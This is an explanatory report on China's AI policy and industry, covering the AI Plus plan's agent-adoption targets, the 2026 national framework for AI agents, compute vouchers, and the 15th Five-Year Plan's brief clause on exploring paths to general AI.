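# China's AI Industry Strategy and National Plans for Frontier AI: Coding, Agents and Self-Improving Systems

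## Who makes AI policy and AI models in China

China's central government sets goals for artificial intelligence in national plans, regulates the AI services that companies offer to the public, and pays for part of the computing and research behind them. Technology firms, start-ups and a small number of state-backed institutes build the leading models. A five-year plan's mention of general AI and a company's release of a coding model are therefore different kinds of evidence about where Chinese AI is heading.

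A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and adapt it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. The *American Affairs* essay *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, for instance, defines it as AI that outperforms expert humans in virtually every domain. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves the development of AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* uses a stricter definition, in which the AI improves itself without human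 help. Under that definition, a company whose engineers use AI to write most of their code is not doing RSI.

### The policy-making bodies

Political power lies with the Communist Party. Its Politburo of 24 senior officials sets the overall direction, and Party commissions oversee the ministries, which also have Party committees inside them. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* maps this bureaucracy as it stood after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. It finds that the top bodies are important for setting direction and granting approval but seldom work on the details of regulation. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the major development plans, while the ministries and commissions below it issue almost all the regulations.

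The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, first worked on AI through computing infrastructure, including a scheme that routes computing demand from coastal cities to data centres in the energy-rich west. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. This role was never announced, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works or how effective it is. The NDRC also leads the implementation of AI Plus, the State Council's programme for putting AI to use across the economy and government. It oversees the National Data Administration, which was founded in 2023 to make more data available to industry. A new state-owned company, China National Data Group, will handle the commercial side of that work, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned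 national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator. It is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which places it close to the top leadership. Companies must register their models with the CAC and test them before release. For most of the past five years, the CAC tested mainly for politically unacceptable content, and Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of all three main AI regulations China had issued by then. Sheehan reports that over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the standards bodies under it have also begun to address AI-enabled cyberattacks, the practical risks of agents and the loss of human control over AI.

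The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial applications and their technical standards. It also does much of the technical work behind the CAC's regulations and co-signs them. With the finance ministry, it oversees a national AI investment fund that started with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). The Ministry of Science and Technology, which probably drafted the 2017 national AI plan, has moved away from domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023. It now advises the leadership on long-term science policy and funds large projects.

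These bodies often act together. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions that lay the groundwork for China's first dedicated policy framework on AI agents, according to the research firm Trivium China.

### What the documents can compel

Chinese law separates legislation from a much larger body of official documents, as Horsley explains in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*. Legislation consists, in descending order of rank, of laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, regulations from the State Council, and rules from ministries and local governments. Below these are "regulatory documents", which by a conservative estimate number in the millions. They also bind the general public, but since 2018 the State Council has barred agencies from using them to create new penalties or licences without a basis in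 law. Courts can review a regulatory document only when someone challenges an official action based on it.

The National People's Congress approves each five-year plan, which sets priorities for every level of government, but companies break no law by ignoring it. State Council "opinions", such as the AI Plus document of August 2025, give ministries and local governments tasks and target dates in one policy area. Ministries then write the implementing documents, which vary most in how binding they are. The Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023, impose duties directly on companies. By contrast, the AI-in-manufacturing document that MIIT and other agencies issued in January 2026 contains numerical targets for 2027 that American Affairs reads as indications of direction. Every province has to pursue the programme, and local officials decide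 the details.

Provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible results in sectors the central government has prioritised, so even a goal with no legal penalty behind it can still lead them to spend a good deal of public money. For example, the NDRC encouraged computing vouchers nationally in December 2023, and local governments now typically pay 30 to 60 percent of what a developer spends on renting computing time to train models. Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost if the chips are Chinese and 30 percent if they are foreign. Some local governments have also opened dedicated AI bureaus, as a district of Guangzhou did in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*.

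### Policy from 2017 to ChatGPT

The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives three goals for China, each with a target for the size of the core AI industry: keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, with an industry of more than 150 billion yuan; reach a world-leading level in some technologies and applications by 2025, with more than 400 billion; and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with more than 1 trillion. The plan also openly lists China's weaknesses, including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Within five months, MIIT issued a three-year action plan with more concrete metrics, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation*.

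China's core AI industry reached over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, exceeding the 2030 target, according to official figures in *КМГ*, an item in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The figure depends on which firms officials count as core, and revenue is a poor measure of whether a country leads in research.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, divide the years since the plan into four periods. They argue that the leadership tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels behind and growth is weak. The first period lasted until early 2020 and brought heavy investment and little regulation. Officials then thought of AI mostly as a set of applications such as facial recognition, speech recognition and factory automation, areas where Chinese firms were already doing well.

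Between 2020 and late 2022 the state reasserted control over technology companies. Regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company, and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. The CAC wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Many provisions were too vague to enforce, such as one that required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", but the rules created the algorithm registry that the CAC later adapted for generative AI.

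ChatGPT showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind, and it arrived in a bad year for the economy. China's economy grew 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The United States had also imposed new export controls in October 2022. They restrict sales to China of the most advanced graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train large models, and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied with the rules, and the US government later tightened the restrictions on one of them, the H20.

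The drafting of the generative AI rules shows the change in attitude most clearly. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all training data and outputs, a requirement no developer could have met. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was much softer. The NDRC signed it second, after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatures as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, and they take this one as a sign that economic recovery had gained priority relative to control.

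### The Politburo and 通用人工智能

The Politburo held its quarterly meeting on the economy in the same month as the CAC's draft. The official summary contained one sentence on AI: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. It calls for attention to developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), an environment that favours innovation, and attention to preventing risk.

Translations differ on what the Politburo wanted developed. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, wrote "AGI" and noted that the term had never before appeared in a Politburo statement. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* and ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* both translate the phrase as "general artificial intelligence". Its first two characters, 通用, mean "general" or "for general use", so the phrase can refer to a machine with human-level ability or to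 a model that handles many tasks, as ChatGPT already did. The same characters appear in a list of basic theories in the 2017 plan, where DigiChina's translators chose "common AI". In a definition Heide quotes, published after the 2023 meeting, the state-run Economic Daily described a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This describes more than a chatbot, but it doesn't mention human-level ability.

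Qian thinks the modest reading is safe for 2017 but much harder to defend for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The choice is less clear for 2023, and a translation that gives only "AGI" hides that ambiguity from readers.

Beijing's city government acted on the leaders' words within weeks, issuing two documents on general AI, which Heide summarises. They called the need for computing power "urgent" and included plans for a partnership between Alibaba's cloud subsidiary and a supercomputing centre to subsidise computing for model developers. The city also promised support for research on reasoning and agentic behaviour, well before agents became a national theme.

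### The response to DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that Singer and Sheehan place squarely at the global frontier. According to American Affairs, commentators overstated the technical advance. Chinese leaders still took confidence from it, inviting AI entrepreneurs to high-level Party meetings and encouraging local governments to adopt AI faster.

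On April 25 the Politburo held a collective study session on AI, its first on the subject since 2018, as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) points out. At such sessions an outside expert lectures the members, and the choice of topic can show what the leadership considers important, according to CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. At this one, Xi urged self-reliance and a strong focus on applications, and called for new laws and risk monitoring. AI Plus followed four months later, with a goal of more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and applications by 2030.

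Government control also increased. Zhejiang's provincial authorities reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's management, and some DeepSeek staff reportedly handed in their passports. New rules required companies to label AI-generated content from September 2025. Meanwhile, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 fell by nearly 50 percent from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan's two drivers had diverged for the first time, with technological confidence high and the economy weak, and Singer and Sheehan did not claim to know which would have more influence. Their account fits the earlier periods well, but three periods are limited evidence for a forecast.

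### The developers

Twelve organisations matter most for what follows.

| Developer | Type | Base | Owner or source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Large firm | Hangzhou | Publicly traded; e-commerce and cloud computing |
| ByteDance | Large firm | Beijing | Privately held; short video and news apps |
| Tencent | Large firm | Shenzhen | Publicly traded; messaging and games |
| Baidu | Large firm | Beijing | Publicly traded; web search |
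| Xiaomi | Large firm | Beijing | Publicly traded; phones, appliances and cars |
| DeepSeek | Start-up | Hangzhou | The hedge fund High-Flyer |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Start-up | Beijing | Publicly traded since January 2026 |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Beijing | Private investors, Alibaba among them |
| MiniMax | Start-up | Shanghai | Publicly traded since January 2026 |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Institute | Beijing | State-affiliated, with city government support |
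| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Institute | Shanghai | State-backed |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute | Institute | Shanghai | State-backed |

The large firms can pay for model development from their established businesses. Start-ups depend more on investors and on selling access to their models, though DeepSeek is unusual in being backed by a hedge fund. The institutes publish research and train people, and some also have a role in policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese officials set up as a first attempt at a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

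Ownership is only a rough guide to how close a developer is to the state. Alibaba is a private-sector company, but in 2017 it founded Zhejiang Lab with the provincial government and Zhejiang University. DeepSeek has no state owner, but provincial officials watch who invests in it. State backing also does not determine a laboratory's research agenda. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that interpret AI Plus creatively to justify work aimed at AGI.

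## The AI Plus plan of August 2025 and its targets for agents

The State Council (2025) completed its Opinions on AI Plus on August 21, 2025 and published them on August 26. The document covers the next ten years and groups its main tasks into six fields.

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared datasets, quicker conversion of research into products |
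| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and operations; smart farm machinery; agents in software, finance, law, transport and trade |
| Consumption | AI assistants, connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots |
| People's livelihoods | Agents in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers; virtual teachers; assisted diagnosis; help with elder care |
| Governance | City operations, government paperwork, public security, environmental monitoring |
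| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

The plan sets goals for three stages. By 2027, China should have integrated AI broadly and deeply with the six fields, and the penetration rate of new-generation intelligent terminals and agents should exceed 70 percent. By 2030, the rate should exceed 90 percent, and AI should be a major source of economic growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The two percentages are the only numerical targets in the document.

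### What the 70 and 90 percent measure

An intelligent terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a connected car, an AI phone, a robot or a smartwatch. The target combines these devices and agents in a single rate, and the Chinese text leaves the list open by adding 等 ("and the like"). Officials could therefore count someone who owns an AI phone but has never used an agent, so the rate could pass 70 percent while few people used agents.

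The Chinese text uses the same term (应用普及率) for both targets. The English translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so its readers may also think the targets measure different things. American Affairs makes a more serious error by applying the percentages to AI's integration with the six fields, a goal for which the State Council set no number.

The larger problem is that the State Council did not specify what total the number of users should be divided by to calculate the penetration rate. It could be people, households, firms or devices. The State Council also did not specify how much use counts as adoption.

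In an invented example, an economy has 100 firms, each with 50 tasks of equal size. If 70 firms use an agent for one task each, adoption is 70 percent, but agents affect only 70 of the 5,000 tasks, or 1.4 percent. If only 20 firms use agents, each for half of its tasks, adoption falls to 20 percent, but the share of tasks affected rises to 10 percent.

No official body appears to have published a definition since. In May 2026 a CAC official repeated the 70 percent figure when answering press questions about new opinions on agents, again without saying what it was a percentage of, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The opinions include a commitment to create a set of indicators for agent development, but not the indicators. Regulators have made more progress on devices. MIIT, the commerce ministry and the market regulator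 have introduced a national standard, GB/Z 177-2026, that defines levels of intelligence for AI terminals and ways to test them, according to 赛迪研究院 (2026), a research institute affiliated with MIIT. The standard could help officials decide which devices to count, but it does not set the denominator for the 70 percent figure.

### Research, compute, data and open source

A separate part of the Opinions covers the resources that all six fields depend on. The State Council supports research on basic theory, new model architectures and "multi-path technology exploration", which suggests that it did not want to commit to one technical approach. It also wants more efficient training and inference (running a trained model), models that handle complex tasks better, and a system for assessing what models can do.

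The compute clause supports AI chips, the software that runs on them, and the "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters that developers need to train the largest models. This makes it the clause most directly relevant to frontier work. In the same clause, the State Council promises cheap cloud computing for everyone else. On data, it wants high-quality datasets, clearer property and copyright rules, and support for synthetic data, which is training material generated by software.

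The plan presents software mainly as an industry that should adopt AI. The State Council wants software companies to redesign their products and to sell models and agents as services. It does not single out coding as an ability that Chinese models should have. A separate clause on open source includes some unusually specific measures. For example, universities should count open-source contributions towards students' course credits and consider such contributions when assessing teaching staff.

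The Opinions do not mention AGI, although general AI entered the Five-Year Plan seven months later. They also do not set a goal of using AI to speed up AI research. The science section lists biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks among the fields for joint innovation with AI.

Analysts disagree on whether the plan shows that China has chosen use over frontier research. Both targets concern use, and the research clauses have no deadlines or budgets, which favours that reading. Officials and advisers have also kept putting applications first. Bai Chong-En, an economist and member of China's top political advisory body, said in March 2026 that China should keep investing in foundation models but that finding strong uses for them mattered more, as People's Daily Online's *'AI milk tea' a taste of new smart economy* (2026) reports. In October a State Council meeting called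 for practical applications to drive technological innovation, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

Ministries have since built on the plan's research clauses. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) include support for high-end training chips and for key laboratories working on brain-inspired AI and world models, which predict how an environment will change in response to an action. In December 2026, MIIT also named chips, basic algorithms and the same two research areas among its priorities, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026).

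The plan is best read as a strategy for applying AI, with research as necessary support. It is weak evidence of how much the state spends on frontier research overall, because the Ministry of Science and Technology funds large projects separately and such a plan would not normally list them.

### Plans for manufacturing, energy and education

Ministries turned the Opinions into plans for individual sectors. The manufacturing measures of January 2026 are the most detailed. Their targets for 2027 include:

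- deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing
- 1,000 "high-level" industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios
- 1,000 benchmark enterprises for other firms to learn from.

These targets are easier to check than the national 70 percent target because officials can count agents and datasets. But they include no test for whether an agent is "high-level", so a ministry under pressure could reach 1,000 by accepting weaker agents.

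An appendix with advice for companies has more useful measures. It recommends that firms using AI in design track how many of its proposed designs they adopt, that those using it in production track missed warnings and false alarms, and that those using it for maintenance track cost savings. These measures would show whether an AI system does useful work, but the appendix offers them to help firms choose and adjust their own models.

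For energy, the National Development and Reform Commission (2025) and the National Energy Administration set goals for 2027 that include deep use of at least five specialised large models in industries such as power grids, coal, and oil and gas. They also call for at least ten demonstration projects, 100 application scenarios and 100 technical standards. By 2030, they want China's AI technology for energy to be generally at a world-leading level. That goal covers specialised systems for tasks such as forecasting renewable power, so China could reach it without having the best general-purpose model.

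The education plan, available in English as CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan*, aims for AI teaching at every stage of schooling by 2030. It also proposes using AI to help decide where to build schools and which degree subjects universities should offer. It proposes agents to speed up scientific research and more effective surveillance of teachers and students in classrooms. Its general goals for 2030 include no adoption percentage.

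### Provinces and vouchers

The State Council told each region to adapt the plan to its own conditions. The central government plans the national computing network and provides part of the investment money, but American Affairs reports that provinces usually have to commit their own funds to get money from the national AI fund. Local governments choose their subsidies and compete for companies.

Compute vouchers are one of their main tools, and companies can spend them on running models as well as training them. A voucher is usually worth about $140,000 to $200,000, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, though Zhejiang province has offered up to 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Shenzhen covers 50 percent of costs for established firms and up to 60 percent for start-ups, while Shanghai has offered to cover 80 percent of training fees.

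A model voucher subsidises the use of an existing model. A small manufacturer, for instance, could use one to buy online access to a model or a licence for it. Many city and provincial governments began issuing these vouchers in 2024, and recipients can spend them only on models registered with the CAC. The vouchers benefit developers indirectly by bringing them paying customers. The manufacturing measures encourage local governments to offer both kinds of voucher but let them set the amounts.

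Neither kind can pay for training a frontier model. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds that compute vouchers are typically enough to train a smaller model for a particular field, or to offset a start-up's running costs. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, Zhejiang's maximum of $1.1 million would buy 550,000 chip-hours, or about 23 days on 1,000 chips. American Affairs estimates that Guizhou province has computing capacity equal to roughly 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis has about four times as much. The same voucher would last about three hours on a cluster the size of Colossus.

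A voucher doesn't increase the supply of advanced chips, which US export controls keep scarce in China, and the largest companies dominate access to the best clusters. A start-up that wants to train a frontier model also has to pay researchers, acquire data and run many experiments before the main training run, so it needs investors or a parent company with other income.

Local rewards other than vouchers give some idea of what officials value. Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a developer that makes a model open source, and 5 million yuan for a product with uses in manufacturing or heavy industry. Guizhou has no frontier model companies and specialises in data centres, which benefit from its cheap hydroelectric power and mild climate.

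Many other places have copied one another. In July 2025, a month before the plan came out, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The manufacturing measures also warn against "rat race" competition, in which many similar firms fight over the same market. The central government relies on competition among local officials to carry out much of the plan, but it also has to limit the resulting waste.

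### Agents and AI-written software in the documents of 2026

The joint opinions that the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued on May 8, 2026 are China's first national document devoted to agents. The three agencies defined agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. They named 19 application scenarios across research, industry, consumption, public welfare and social governance, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports.

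In the opinions, the agencies also call for better general-purpose foundation models and more research on planning, tool use, long-term memory and cooperation between agents. They propose registration platforms where agents would have digital identities and declare their capabilities, so that agents from different companies could find and interact with one another.

The most important provision for everyday users is that developers should separate the decisions only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user keeps the final say over all of them. A shopping agent would need a clear rule on whether it can pay without asking. The agencies want filing requirements, testing and product recalls for sensitive sectors, and mainly self-assessment and industry rules for office work and entertainment. Geopolitechs sums up the approach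 as "deploy first, govern along the way". That is a fair description of the scenarios, but less so of the sensitive sectors, where regulators will determine the permitted uses.

Software development is a small but definite part of these policies. One of the 19 scenarios, research and development assistance, includes software engineering agents that analyse requirements, design a program's structure, and generate and test code. The manufacturing measures had already covered software development in more detail in January. In them, MIIT and its partners want agents for programming, requirements analysis and testing, along with standardised datasets for software development and a testing database that simulates problems such as network faults. They want development to shift from "human-dominated" to "intelligent collaborative".

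A separate national programme may follow. Xinhua's *AI commercial application burgeoning all over China* (2026) reported in May that a dedicated "AI plus software" action would be launched, but it gave no date, and the action's text does not appear to have been published.

Two phrases in the implementing documents sound close to self-improving AI. The manufacturing measures call for software with "self-evolution capabilities", which in context means programs that rearrange their own modules and tune their own performance, a much narrower idea than a model that helps build a better model. Chongqing's draft AI Plus plan for 2026–2030 has a heading on speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of agents (智能体内生进化). The heading alone could refer to agents that learn from experience or to steady product improvement. The city issued the draft for public comment, so the wording may change.

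### Adoption since the plan

Figures published since August 2025 show rapid growth, but they measure different things. In December 2025, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 percent of the population, used generative AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026). Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 the number had passed 700 million, and the share of the population had passed 50 percent. Both figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes the country's standard statistics on internet use.

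The December figure counts users broadly, including anyone who had used a generative AI product in the previous six months, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). About 76 percent of users asked questions, while only 10.8 percent, or some 65 million people, generated code. The mid-2026 report gives exactly the same shares for questions and for images and video as the December one, so it may have reused the earlier survey.

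According to the market research firm IDC, the share of industrial enterprises using AI and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. The NDRC cited these figures on August 29, 2025, three days after the State Council published the plan, so the 2025 figure can't cover the whole year and the plan can't have caused the increase.

In December 2026 an MIIT official gave a lower figure, saying that more than 30 percent of manufacturers "above the designated size", the statistical category for larger firms, used AI. The figure is probably lower because MIIT and IDC counted different firms or different kinds of use, not because AI use fell. Neither figure separates agents from other AI.

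IDC and Inspur, a Chinese company that sells AI servers, estimate that China has 4.95 million active agents in 2026, out of 79.4 million worldwide (WAM, *China's active AI agents projected to reach 197 million by 2030*, 2026). That is about one agent for every 280 people in China, although many people can share an agent. Companies shipped more than 100 million smart devices, including AI phones and computers, in the first half of 2026 alone. If officials keep combining devices and agents in one rate, devices will probably account for most of it.

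Estimates of total use are an even less direct measure of the penetration rate. The China Telecom Research Institute expects China to consume 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, according to The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that models process. A few companies running agents around the clock could raise that total sharply even if no new firms adopted AI.

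## The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 and later official statements on general AI

Unlike AI Plus, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, mentions general AI, though only in half a sentence. The first half of that sentence encourages innovation in multimodal models (which handle images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a physical body, usually a robot's) and swarm intelligence (many machines or programs working together). The second half, 探索通用人工智能发展路径, calls for exploring paths to develop 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Chinese wording appears in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online forum post.

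English versions of the clause differ in meaning. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft of March 5, has "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a translation by a technical assistance project on Chinese legal reform, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese has no word for "actively", so EUCLERA's version makes the government sound keener than the original does.

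Xinhua's translation gives only the more ambitious meaning of the term. Because Xinhua is a state agency, this is some evidence that officials don't mind foreign readers taking the clause as a reference to AGI. But its translators did not draft the plan, so their wording is not proof of what the drafters meant.

### Where the clause stands in the plan

The plan has 62 chapters in 18 parts, and the clause is in chapter 12, which covers computing power, algorithms and data. The section around it starts with basic theory and model design, then covers more efficient ways of training and running models. The two sentences after the clause cover models for particular industries and the evaluation of what models can do. The clause sets no deadline or budget and names no responsible ministry.

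Other subjects get far more space. The preceding section, on computing infrastructure, runs to nine sentences in EUCLERA's translation. Applications fill all of chapter 13, which includes a box with an entry for each of the six AI Plus fields. Chips appear among the technologies in which China wants "decisive breakthroughs", in a list of AI research projects, and in the chapter on applications.

A box on frontier science contains a second, even shorter reference, a goal under brain science to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The box's separate entry for AI covers high-performance chips, basic software, model design, research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs) and data governance, but does not mention general AI.

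The forum post infers from the clause's shortness that the drafters probably don't understand how important AGI would be. This inference is weak because a five-year plan also has to cover pensions, coal and the armed forces, and planners can assign ministries far more concrete tasks on data centres or hospitals than on a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. The clause's length is better evidence of what officials think they can plan for than of what they believe about AGI.

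AI as a whole is much more prominent in the 2026 plan than in the 2021 plan. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert responses to the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in 2021. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 30 in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The two counts probably follow different rules, for example on whether each "AI+" heading is a separate mention, but either would be a large increase.

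### "Extraordinary measures" for chips

The strongest language in the technology chapters concerns the inputs to AI. In Chapter 8, the government promises "extraordinary measures", or "unconventional measures" in EUCLERA's translation, to achieve breakthroughs in six priority areas: integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears in the next section, with quantum technology, biotechnology and new energy, where the government promises stronger planning and faster breakthroughs but no extraordinary measures.

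The plan does not define the phrase, but the same section mentions methods such as open competitions for research projects, special arrangements for assigning experts to major tasks, prizes, and subsidies that the state pays only after a project has delivered results. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* cites an article in Study Times, the journal of the Central Party School, that explained the phrase as a change in thinking, organisation and policy tools. The article gave the American and European chip acts as foreign examples of unconventional methods, including large subsidies and requirements to produce locally.

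Trivium concludes that officials should feel free to move faster and use more tools. It also notes that no document from the Two Sessions, the annual March meetings of China's legislature and its top political advisory body, explicitly calls for a sweeping replacement of foreign technology or a massive new subsidy programme in these sectors. The phrase therefore gives officials political cover for spending they have not yet announced.

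Money may not solve the main problem, which is making advanced chips. Trivium's Kendra Schaefer argues in the DigiChina forum that this is now an engineering problem and that the state can do little more to speed up progress. But the state can get more out of the chips China already has. The plan includes a national network to send computing work to underused data centres, tighter control over where local governments build new ones, and a push to move organisations onto large public clouds. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

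Financial incentives favour Chinese hardware even where no rule requires it. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management reports in the same forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Z.ai adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final because, in practice, public-sector customers expected it.

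As with general AI, the government has chosen to investigate the hardware for frontier training before committing to it. The AI Plus plan supported "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, but the Five-Year Plan includes only feasibility studies for building them.

### General models and industry models

The sentence after the clause on general AI calls for general-purpose large models and industry-specific models to develop together. A general-purpose model can write an essay or a program, while an industry model might help a hospital read scans or a grid operator forecast demand. The two often depend on each other, since a developer can make an industry model by training a general one further on specialist data. The government wants companies to decide where to deploy models and how to improve them based on which applications are valuable.

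Concordia AI takes this as further evidence that Beijing is not relying only on scaling, the approach of improving models by using more data and computing power. To Qian, the same passage suggests that the drafters saw general AI and general-purpose large models as separate things, because they wrote about one in one sentence and the other in the next. If so, translating 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" misses the distinction.

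Qian's argument is a good one, but it shows only that the drafters probably meant something beyond today's general-purpose models. They could have had in mind a more versatile and independent system without setting human-level ability as the standard.

### Was it the first official mention?

Trivium describes the clause as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. Concordia calls it the first in such a document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023. The two descriptions conflict only in part, because Concordia includes the study session in its comparison and Trivium refers only to policy documents.

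The 2023 mention was in the official summary of the Politburo's April meeting on the economy, rather than a study session. Such a summary records what the leaders want but doesn't assign tasks as a plan does, so Trivium could reasonably leave it out. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, which also used the Chinese term, is harder to exclude. Trivium's claim holds only if the term meant general-purpose AI in 2017 and AGI in 2026. A safer claim is that no earlier five-year plan called for the country to pursue general AI.

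The State Council had already set adoption targets covering agents in August 2025, so their appearance in the plan was less sudden than Trivium suggests. Trivium treats it as a sign of startling speed, arguing that agents had become popular only in the previous few months.

### What analysts infer from "explore"

Most of the debate about the clause concerns the verb "explore." Trivium thinks it suggests that Beijing is not yet convinced that scaling is the only route to more general AI, and adds that officials may be reluctant to build a national strategy on a concept that experts still dispute. Concordia infers that the government has neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any single approach.

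Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, puts more weight on "pathways" and on which document contains the clause. General AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the Government Work Report, which sets priorities for a single year, so she concludes that officials see it as a longer-term goal. The treatment of agents supports her conclusion, because the 2026 work report calls for faster adoption of them and the government evidently considered them ready for this year's agenda. Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI", but her reading of the timing would hold under either translation.

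Others in the forum pay less attention to the verb. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society mentions the clause at the end of a list of technologies the plan promotes, and mainly argues that AI has become the organising idea for a broad industrial transformation. Chorzempa notes the common contrast between American laboratories racing to AGI and Chinese companies spreading open models, but finds that the two governments' plans use strikingly similar language about speed and strategic competition.

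In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) finds the government's tone in the plan as a whole "remarkably subdued". Yet Chinese developers made seven of the 28 most capable language models in one index in March. According to Caixin's AI-generated digest of the piece, the tone reflects fear of job losses, especially among science and engineering graduates, and state money goes to industrial automation ahead of cutting-edge research. The 52 mentions of AI that Chorzempa counts do not contradict Chen, because most of the plan's text on AI is about using it.

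"Explore" is a routine verb in Chinese planning. EUCLERA's translation also uses it for computing centres abroad, prize-based research funding, and systems of governance involving "natural persons, digital persons, and intelligent robots". Officials seem to use it for ideas they want tried before they commit to them. That fits the view, shared by Trivium, Concordia and Costigan, that the commitment is weak. It gives little support to Trivium's more specific point about scaling. The sentence on general and industry models is better evidence for that point.

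### How scientists reach the leadership

Politburo study sessions let scientists brief China's leaders directly. The lecturer at the April 2025 session on AI was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University whose research includes computer vision and ways of combining human and machine intelligence. According to the official readout, Zheng explained the subject and made recommendations, and the members then held a discussion. The readout covers Xi's remarks at length but gives no details of the lecture, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas, if any, came from Zheng.

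Xi's own words are easier to trace. Concordia finds that the Five-Year Plan's language on safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response closely resembles what he said at that session. Xi used almost the same combination again in July 2026. His phrase reached the national plan in less than a year, which makes a chance to brief the leadership valuable, but this does not show that Zheng suggested the phrase.

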